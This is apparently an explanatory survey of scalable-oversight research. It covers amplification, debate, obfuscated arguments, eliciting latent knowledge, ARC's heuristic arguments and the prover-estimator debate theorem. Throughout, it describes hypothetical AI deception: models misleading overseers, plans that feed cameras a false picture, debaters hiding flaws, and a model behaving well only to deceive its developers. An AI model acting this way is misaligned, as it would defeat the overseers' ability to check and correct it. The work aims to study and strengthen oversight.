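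Christiano replied that even people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He also thought machine-learning systems could be made to do things that seemed harder to him than Yudkowsky's example. He described their dispute as being about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. The relay did not settle it, because people on both sides expected it to go badly.

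Wentworth's argument is weaker if the smallest pieces of a problem can get larger as training proceeds. As one commenter told him, each round of amplification trains a stronger model. In the 64-item shuffle, the model learned to answer in one step questions that had first taken several. Later workers in Yudkowsky's example would likewise already know algebra when they started.

Debate also avoids part of the difficulty because nobody has to split up the search for an answer. One AI that knows calculus can invent the training method by itself. The judge then has to decide whether some claim about the method is true, for example that it trains a certain network in half the time. An experiment can settle that even if the judge doesn't know calculus.

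Yudkowsky does not think people will be able to check an AI's work, at least where it matters most. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he argued that any AI able to change the world's prospects will do so by using facts that its overseers don't know. If people could work out every effect of its plan in advance, the AI would be weaker than people in that field. He compared the overseers to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner but can't tell from it why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics it uses.

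This is a strong argument against relying on a judge who receives only the design. In a debate, the judge also hears from two systems that know the physics, one of which gains by exposing a false explanation. Physics courses show that people can learn much of the subject in short steps. But a course takes months, and a student who finishes it is no longer a lay judge. Barnes's group used physics puzzles to try to find out whether debaters can replace the course with a few claims that a layperson can check, but it did not succeed.

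### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Yudkowsky argued that even if people can split the work, the result might still be unsafe, because alignment, in the sense of pursuing what the operators want, does not automatically pass from the parts of a system to the whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The whole system handles Chinese, though the man understands none of it. Similarly, kind and honest people could run a computer program by hand, and their kindness would not affect the program because none of them would know what it did.

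Amplification faces a dilemma. If workers who each have one day only carry out steps, their good intentions cannot steer the result. If they have to understand the work in order to steer it, they can do only what a person can understand in a day. The group might get past that limit by generating many designs and keeping those its members rate most highly, but a powerful search of this kind would tend to find designs that manipulate the raters.

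Wentworth thinks a similar selection could happen even if nobody planned a search. Someone far down the tree ignores the question and sends up an urgent message for the person at the top. If the message is compelling enough, the next person passes it on. In a tree with billions of members, the messages that reach the top will be the ones people are most inclined to repeat, whether or not they are true.

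Christiano conceded that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if it can add capability without causing such a search. But he argued that the harm comes from specific optimisation pressures, not from combining safe parts in itself. Designers can therefore try to start with weak agents that lack these pressures, combine the agents in ways that don't add any, and repeat. *Factored Cognition*, a talk about Ought's research, made the similarly limited claim that bad outcomes would have to come through a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. It described this as "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a better place to start.

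The training step adds a further risk. Imitation attracted Yudkowsky to the scheme because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. But copying something perfectly can take more ability than outdoing it. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model able to copy people perfectly would therefore have to be dangerously capable already, and a weaker model's copies might differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer could examine how the model reached its answers and that other techniques could limit its worst behaviour, but he called both of these hard problems.

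Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected in 2022 that current research plans mostly neglect what he called the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system's capabilities to start generalising very widely at some point, while its alignment generalises much less well. Amplification relies on small steps, and a sudden jump would make the system far more capable than its supervisor. This is a forecast about how AI will develop, so experiments on splitting tasks cannot test it.

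A system built from checkable parts might also be safe but too slow to compete. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would leave an alignment method "almost totally doomed". Participants in the relay spent 12 hours of work per solved problem, counting failures, which is 8 to 36 times the 20 to 90 minutes that one person would need. They were beginners, though, and would presumably get faster.

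### Language models on divided work

Language models have since made it possible to test decomposition with any number of cheap, identical workers. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* gave nested arithmetic expressions to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When the model answered directly, it got 15% right with one level of nesting, 4% with two and 2% with three. When it worked in separate steps, it got 66%, 39% and 17%. Splitting the task improved accuracy at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly as nesting increased, because a single wrong step spoils the final answer.

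Voting can fix errors of this kind. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the leading models of the time almost always failed with more than five or six disks. The new system gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only what it needed for that move, and completed all the moves without a mistake. Relatively small models were sufficient.

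For each move, the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

A model that is right 99% of the time would normally make its first mistake after about 100 moves. With a lead of three votes, it would have about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and with a lead of four, about a 99% chance.

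This result counts against any general claim that work must fail when thousands of short-lived workers pass it along. It also suggests why the relay went so differently. Each worker in the puzzle gets everything relevant, because the position of 20 disks fits in a line or two of text, while the relay's volunteers got ten pages of notes and had to work out which parts mattered.

Meyerson and colleagues included the strategy in the prompt and took the definition of a step as given, so the puzzle does not test whether anyone can find a good way to split a problem. They call the automatic discovery of good decompositions a separate, open question, and it is the one Wentworth and Yudkowsky were asking. The rules of the puzzle also make mistakes easy to define. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), which uses the same puzzle, defines only three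 kinds of invalid move: taking a disk that isn't on top, placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and putting a disk back where it was. No one could write such a list for a step in designing a transit system. For open-ended problems, then, the experiment shows that people or models that already have a good decomposition can carry it out reliably, which is useful but was not the main point in dispute.

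It is even weaker evidence about honesty. Voting works here because Meyerson and colleagues chose steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a four-vote lead cuts the right answer's chance of winning to about 16%. In the primality example, where the copies wrongly agreed that one interval held no factor, more votes would make that answer look more certain. The same would happen if a model had learned to mislead its overseers on some subject, since every copy would have learned to do so. The system discards badly formatted or otherwise suspicious replies, partly to catch errors that several copies share, but a deliberately false reply can be well formatted.

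## The case for turning to other research

Within a few years of Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments, several people who had proposed or tested debate and amplification were working on something else. Their moves support the view that the problems with decomposition are serious enough, or would take long enough to fix, that researchers should work on other things. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, explained his move in detail. He was worried less about obfuscated arguments than about a problem that would remain even if debate worked as well as anyone could hope.

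### Christiano's worst-case standard

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano aims to avoid egregious misalignment, his term for when an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether a training method avoids this usually depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what very large networks learn and how they behave in new situations. He wants a method that works however those facts turn out, so he rejects a method as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. The story may be unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything known about the world.

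This is a very demanding test, but Christiano thought it might make the research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail is quicker than working out how it will behave in practice. He could also use simple, extreme examples, since a method that works in every case must work in those too. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passed. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, he said most people around him doubted it could be done but were still excited for him to try.

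By Christiano's standard it hardly matters how often obfuscated arguments arise, because one plausible case is enough. The story he told against amplification and debate, however, was about knowledge that no argument can convey:

1. An AI learns from a huge collection of videos by gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors. It ends up with a model of physics that predicts what cameras will show, and also what happens off camera, such as which code a computer is running.
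2. Finding this model took far more work than the AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results were too numerous to store. Nobody can split that work into pieces for an assistant in amplification or a debater in debate.
3. A developer who refuses to use the model falls behind competitors. A developer who does use it may pick a plan in which hacked computers feed the cameras a pleasant fiction, because the people rating the plan have no access to what happens off camera.

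Barnes described to Filan a smaller version of the problem, in which a debater may be right and still have no usable argument. Suppose a debater believes that an approach to physics problems works best only because it has worked best so far. The debater could claim one success rate for the approach on the first half of its training examples and another on the second half. The opponent would dispute one half, the debater would split that half again, and so on down to single examples. This tree of subclaims is sound, but neither debater can follow it, because an efficient model does not store how each rule performed on each example.

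### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this problem into a research programme. They imagined a vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

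The predictor has to represent the theft, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and his co-authors therefore wanted to train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions using the predictor's internal information. People can train it only on cases they understand, but two quite different reporters give the same answers in all those cases. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor has worked out, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

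| Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| It is there, and people can tell | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken it, and people can tell | No | No |
| A thief has taken it, and the video hides this from people | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first two rows, so it cannot distinguish between the reporters. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

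Debate and amplification are supposed to help people understand more, so that they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that both would work, producing assistants that did research and reported it honestly, and still found a counterexample to this approach. Gradient descent may give a model some kinds of knowledge using much less compute than any process of reasoning that people can follow. They gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute. With the same amount of compute, the assistants would then always have less knowledge than the predictor, and a plan could exploit the difference.

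Repairing the rules of debate would not answer this objection, since Christiano and his co-authors had already granted that debate worked. But they called the gap plausible without showing that it exists, and allowed that someone might yet prove that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. A reader who wants a method for systems likely to exist soon, rather than for every possible system, has less reason to give up on debate because of this objection.

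Christiano's next idea was imitative generalisation, which Barnes explained to Filan with an example about dog breeds. Suppose every husky in the training pictures stands on snow. An ordinary network may learn to recognise snow and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a written guide that people who don't know dog breeds find believable and can use to label the training pictures correctly. They would reject "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow" in favour of a description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog. They would then use the guide to label new pictures, and a model would learn from their labels.

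Barnes didn't think anyone had a workable version. One guide that fits the training pictures very well is "copy whatever this large network says", which leaves people trusting a network they don't understand. Christiano and colleagues added that the best model of the world might not contain anything corresponding to a diamond or a robber. A person using such a model could predict the video perfectly without knowing whether the diamond was still there.

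### Heuristic arguments

ARC then looked for a way to explain a network's behaviour that does not depend on a person following the explanation. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by reasoning about how a computation works, without proving the answer. For example, suppose a program raises an alarm when two of its parts both give a signal, and each gives one on 10% of inputs. If nothing connects the parts, a sensible first estimate is that the alarm goes off 1% of the time. If someone notices that both depend on the same piece of data, the estimate should go up, perhaps as far as 10%. Each new observation about the program improves the estimate without anyone having to run it.

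In the vault example, such an argument might explain that the predicted video normally shows a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a thief replaces the diamond with a picture, the video looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. That would be a reason to reject the plan, even if nobody could work out how the theft happened.

Heuristic arguments might also help with rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, a developer would have to test about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An estimate based on the model's structure might reveal the risk with fewer tests. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the structure of the computation can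 estimate it at least as well.

### Barnes, Ought and OpenAI

Barnes had stopped working on debate by the time she spoke to Filan in 2021. She believed that no further rule change would fix obfuscated arguments, and said that her group had become "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" to move on. She still hoped that someone would test whether people can tell such arguments from honest ones. Her decision was a judgement about where to spend her time, and she did not claim it proved that debate had failed.

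She later led a group at ARC that tested whether AI models had dangerous capabilities. The group worked separately from Christiano's theorists and became an independent organisation, METR. Evaluations of this kind measure what a model is capable of doing, such as completing long technical tasks without help. Developers can use the results as a warning about a system that people cannot supervise, but the evaluations do not provide a way to supervise it.

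Ought moved from experiments on volunteers to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers, but it kept using decomposition. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought split questions about papers into steps for language models, then examined the steps to find where an answer had gone wrong. The aim had changed from testing whether decomposition could handle any problem to making it useful for one kind of problem.

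OpenAI's researchers turned to models that write critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), models trained to critique summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a model trained to critique computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. An answer followed by a critique is roughly the first exchange of a debate, after which a person decides. A critique helps only when the critic can find the flaw, so it doesn't help with an obfuscated argument.

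### Does the same difficulty come back?

The problems these researchers took up have a lot in common with the one they left. Saunders and colleagues found that even large models seemed to have knowledge of flaws that they did not put into critiques, which is the gap between knowing and arguing that worried Christiano. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also returns to debate and amplification at one point. It describes a person, with AI assistants, studying a model that makes excellent predictions and trying to work out which parts of it correspond to the diamond. The aim was to be convinced that a team of people, "or a debate/amplification tree", could do this given enough time.

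Heuristic arguments avoid part of this difficulty because no judge has to read them. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a researcher who had recently returned to ARC wrote that, for a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes to find a single explanation of about the same size. An algorithm would use this explanation to answer questions about the network. An explanation succeeds if it gives accurate estimates for a given amount of computation. A persuasive but false argument would fail this test, though it might win a debate.

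However, somebody still has to find the explanation. A network may do something reliably even though nobody can feasibly find out why, just as Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong even though he cannot feasibly find the flaw. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as executive director, Christiano considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. But he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

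David Matolcsi worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025 and had become very sceptical of its approach by the time he wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One of his objections was that some regularities have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and there is little more to say. But if an explanation can treat facts like that as given, it might also treat "this model behaves well when asked" as given, even though the model could be behaving well only to deceive its developers.

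The 2026 comment replied that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take only facts about the outside data as given. Among those facts, it should prefer simple ones. A few parameters can represent the link between "Barack" and "Obama", whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is more definite than ARC's a year earlier, but ARC has not tested it on real data and does not plan to until it can explain networks in simpler settings.

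So far the results come from much easier cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gave a method that beats random sampling, in theory and in experiments, for a simple type of untrained network. Such a network has learned nothing, so the method did not have to explain any learned behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid for the work partly with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, which also supports research on debate. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. The second bet is about trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

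Christiano's estimates in *Returning to ARC* do not support a general move away from existing methods. He estimated a 20–30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, those methods will break down, meaning that developers can no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that case and gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also thought developers could push existing methods much harder than they do, and considered this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

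## The case for better rules: doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

Irving, with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind, drew a narrower conclusion from the 2020 finding than Barnes did. They treated obfuscated arguments as a fault in one set of rules, which requires Bob to find the false subclaim. The factoring example shows that he sometimes can't, but it does not show that every set of rules must require him to.

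The example also gave theorists a precise problem to work on. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate rules could guarantee an honest debater a strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation, even if the answer has no argument short enough to write out for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, compares the aim to cryptography. Engineers rely on encryption methods partly because mathematicians can prove them secure under stated assumptions. The theorists want the same kind of proof for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

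### Doubly-efficient debate

The first repair is to ban subclaims that a person can't judge. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check one at a time, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes.

Suppose Alice again claims that N, the product of two large primes, is prime. She can no longer use "No factor of N lies in this interval" as a step, because a person can't judge it. She could try every possible divisor, but for a 617-digit number she would never finish writing. She could instead write out a fast primality test, but because the test shows that N is not prime, she would have to falsify a line. Bob runs the same test, compares the two versions, and points to the first line that differs.

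To prove a general result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues modelled the person as a human-judgement oracle, which answers simple yes-or-no questions correctly. The debaters may consult it as often as they like, because their queries represent a model predicting from its training what a person would say. When the judge consults it, a real person has to answer, so only the judge's questions count towards the human effort required.

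For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, and the judge asks a fixed number of questions regardless of T. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge, whereas the 2018 protocol was efficient only for the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which studies a version of this protocol, points out that the judge can then supervise computations it could not carry out itself.

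Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws. People disagree about which flaws are clear, so when Alice leaves out a study, she also predicts what share of people would call it clearly flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, human raters consider the study, and she wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

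Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every prediction is off by one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most about K points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even with K fixed at 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a version that the group verified by computer uses different constants.

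K can be large for legal contracts, an example Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to motivate their work. Misplaced commas in contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a contract is acceptable only when every clause is, and raters are not unanimous about the clauses, K is about as large as the number of clauses, and the judge would do less work by reading the contract.

### When the full argument is too long to write

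A bigger drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their later paper that, for the pull request, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 version of debate was attractive largely because nobody had to write out the full argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether a complete argument of this kind always exists. Many computer scientists accept the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. An AI's reasoning and a person's judgement are both computations, so on this view there should be a version of the AI's reasoning that a person can check. But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. A model may have learned a quick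 rule of thumb from all its training data, and justifying the rule to a person might take an argument as long as the data. Christiano gives a similar example of a model of physics that gradient descent found and nobody can explain.

Alice could shorten the argument by writing out only the part under dispute, but then obfuscated arguments would work again. Suppose her own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument has a million steps. If she writes her own 1,000 and expands only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. However, her first list now contains steps that only a model can judge, and she can include some that no model can judge, such as claims about factors in an interval. Bob then doesn't know which step to pick.

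The post describes an attempt to catch Alice pretending to know such things. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy answers incorrectly, Bob can prove it because he knows the factors. If it admits it doesn't know, this suggests Alice was bluffing when she claimed to know the same kind of thing about N.

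This works only if Bob can invent questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he secretly knows. With factoring, he can choose the factors first and multiply them. For some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, finding even one question together with its answer is intractable. A commenter also pointed out that Alice's copy can say "I don't know" to Bob's question while Alice still claims to know about N. One of the researchers conceded that they couldn't yet define when two questions are similar enough for the copy's ignorance to count against Alice. By then the group had found a different protocol that it thought had better properties.

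### A round of prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins.

The debate starts with Alice answering yes or no and Bob giving a probability that the answer is yes. The system makes a random draw with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round after that begins with one claim and Bob's probability for it:

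1. Alice says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and gives a rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The system uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, then applies Alice's rule to get a result for the claim.
5. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. If she said "about right", neither gains anything.
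6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the draw. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so later mistakes are penalised more heavily.

A small example shows why an honest Alice can win. Her code is correct, but Bob puts the chance of that at only 40%, which she says is too low. She then offers three subclaims, each about a separate set of tests, and argues that the code works if at least two of them are true. All three are true. If Bob now estimates them honestly, his probabilities imply a 100% chance that the code works. This is 60 points above his first estimate, so he loses 0.6 times the stakes.

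To avoid contradicting himself, Bob has to be wrong about the subclaims too. He keeps those errors smallest by saying there is a 60% chance that exactly two of the three are false, with each pair equally likely, which makes him wrong by 40 points on each subclaim. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. If the stakes are now 1.5 times as high, he again stands to lose 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. He can pass a smaller error down to the next round in the same way, but the stakes rise just as fast, and he takes the loss when a person eventually judges the last claim.

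Bob made Alice less likely to get her initial reward by starting at 40%. The stakes there are 1.5 times lower than in the first round, so this saved him only 0.4, and he ends up worse off than if he had been honest from the start.

### An argument with a hidden flaw

Now suppose Alice lies, and again claims that N is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob knows from his primality test that N is not prime, so he gives her claim no chance of being true. He says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his first one, because if exactly one subclaim is false, the ten cannot all be true.

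Alice picks a subclaim and has to say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying too high does no better. If she splits the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each of them a 1% chance of containing the factor, and she still can't find a mistake in his estimates.

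Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general case. Alice gives q subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 1/q, and if she hides the flaw again in the next round, it is off by at most 1/q². Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it is tiny. Bob now has to state his uncertainty accurately, whereas he could win the old game only by factoring N.

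Brown-Cohen and Irving give a similar example from code review, in which a pull request puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where, and the author may not know either. Bob can assign low probabilities to Alice's claims about such code, and she will be unable to show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. She would have to provide enough reliable tests that the code probably works even if some of the tests are poor evidence.

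### What stability requires

Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires all ten of her subclaims to be true, and they are. Bob can still say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but the probability he gives each subclaim is only 10 percentage points too low. Alice can catch him in principle, but the reward for catching him becomes very small if he does this at every level.

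How well an honest Alice does therefore depends on her argument's stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small chance of changing the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, his probability for the conclusion is within ρ × ε of the truth. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, which is why Bob gained nothing by passing his error down in the example with three sets of tests, where ρ was 1.5.

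The table gives ρ for ten true subclaims under different rules for combining them. The last column shows the average reward an honest Alice can count on after three levels of splitting, as a share of the stakes in the last round.

| The conclusion holds if | ρ | Honest prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| all ten subclaims are true | 10 | 0.0001 |
| at least nine are true | 5 | 0.0016 |
| at least six are true | 2 | 0.0625 |
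| at least three are true | 1.25 | 0.41 |

In the first row, the protocol is no better than letting Bob guess which branch to follow in a tree of 1,000 leaves. In the third row, the tree is just as large, but the reward for honesty is hundreds of times larger. So the protocol is useful for arguments that can tolerate some error, and much less useful for long arguments in which every step has to be correct.

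Researchers in some fields already check for something like stability. When they combine many studies, for example, they often drop one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. One question that would fail such a check, suggested by a commenter on the 2025 post, is whether the tallest person alive is a man. If men and women were almost equally tall, a tiny change in the estimated chance that a random man is taller than a random woman could reverse the answer.

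ρ turns out to be a quantity that complexity theorists already knew as fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues use the same quantity in a later protocol. They explain it as a measure of how far someone can shift a function's output without noticeably changing how often each input is true.

### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and co-authored the July 2026 revision. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability given how the earlier subclaims turned out, whereas the corrected one limits changes in its marginal probability, meaning the probability of the subclaim taken by itself.

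Suppose Alice's ten subclaims are all true and her conclusion needs at least six of them. Bob says there is a 10% chance that the first is false, and that if it is, all the others are false too. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, so he is only 10 points off on each, but he also gives the conclusion a 10% chance of being false. If he instead says there is a 20% chance that a random group of five subclaims is false, he still gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but the conclusion's chance of being false rises to 20%.

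The original definition did not cover this strategy because it considered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever happens to the other subclaims. Errors of that kind rarely coincide, so a majority vote looks almost perfectly safe. But Bob's estimate for the second subclaim falls from certainty to zero if the first turns out false. The corrected definition counts his strategy as a small error on every subclaim, which gives a majority of ten a ρ of 2.

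This also affects a method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose for making arguments more stable. For each question put to the human judge, Alice would find several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote among them, an idea John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the evidence may share a blind spot. If every piece relies on the same mistaken source, they all fail together, and checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that questions to the judge can't establish whether evidence is independent, and that someone would need to know how the evidence was produced.

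The correction is an argument for stating the problem mathematically, since outsiders could see exactly which step failed and replace it. It also shows how much depends on the definition of stability, because two versions that sound nearly the same in words differ greatly in which arguments they allow.

### The theorem

Write L(x) for the correct answer to a question x, A(x) for Alice's answer, and V for her total reward. The question has length n, the debate has d levels, and E and P stand for an average and a probability. The revised result has two parts:

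- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice knows the answers to all her own subclaims on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, and her splits are ρ-stable on at least a share 1 − γ. Then she has an honest strategy for which E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy that Alice might use, and every η > 0, there is a Bob of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) for whom E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η, averaged over questions.

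If η is small, an Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most about 70% of what an honest Alice is sure of earning. Soundness doesn't require her argument to be stable or either debater to know whether the subclaims are true. If the argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit on average.

"Size" is the number of gates in a circuit where each gate may consult Alice, so Bob's effort is measured relative to hers. The proof constructs Bob in steps, starting with one who thinks every combination of answers is equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. This procedure is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it needs. After those adjustments, Alice can't reliably exploit Bob's errors, though he may still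 be wrong about many individual subclaims.

Nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. Training would have to find one without knowing the answers. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) reports an early attempt with language models.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true in that it grows only polynomially with the length of the question, but it can still be very large. The factor q·2^(3q) is about 1,500 with three subclaims per claim and about 11 billion with ten, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The theorem is therefore useful only if q stays small. Unstable arguments also increase the effort Bob needs. For him to notice a lie, η has to be smaller than the honest reward. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, that reward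 is 1/2,048, so 1/η² is more than four million. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less effort.

### Stackelberg equilibrium

In the soundness result, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the order in which they choose matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best reply. The leader therefore chooses the strategy that gives it the highest payoff after the follower's reply. For example, a shop that has to print its price list before a rival sets its own prices is a leader. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the leader and Bob is the follower.

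Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty wins in this kind of equilibrium. If the conditions on Alice's knowledge and on stability each fail for at most a fraction ε of questions, and neither player can gain much by switching strategy, then Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For example, if ε is 1%, she answers more than 95% of them correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice during training, so that he is always close to his best reply when she learns from a debate. Otherwise she might be rewarded for lies that a better-trained Bob would catch. They also suggest that a developer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded, since it will stay below a known level if she often answers wrongly. A weak Bob would undermine this check as well, because a dishonest Alice could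 score highly against him.

### Remaining limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds on average. In a single debate, the rewards involve random draws and are only loosely linked to the truth, so a judge can't always tell which side is right. If Alice lies on one question in a thousand, she loses only about a thousandth of her expected reward. That rate of lying might be acceptable for routine code, but much less so if she lies only on the few questions where it would do serious damage.

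The two debaters also need similar knowledge. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would stop Alice from hiding a flaw she knew about and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the paper assumes Alice and Bob have the same abilities and rules of thumb, as copies of one model would, and that Bob ideally has access to Alice's thoughts or to the text she is working from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't estimate well.

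An honest Alice must be able to answer the original question and every subclaim she uses, down to the ones a person judges. Barnes described to Filan a debater who trusts an approach to physics problems because it has worked before. That debater could not answer every subclaim and would lose despite being right. Alice also loses with a correct argument if all the splits she can find are unstable. She needs only one stable split, and training gives her a reason to look for it, but the theorem does not establish how often one exists for the questions people care about.

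The designers also have to choose ρ, which sets how fast the stakes rise, before training. If ρ is too low for an argument, Bob's error can shrink faster than the stakes grow, and he may gain by misjudging a correct answer. If ρ is too high, the reward for honesty is very small on every question, including those with very stable arguments.

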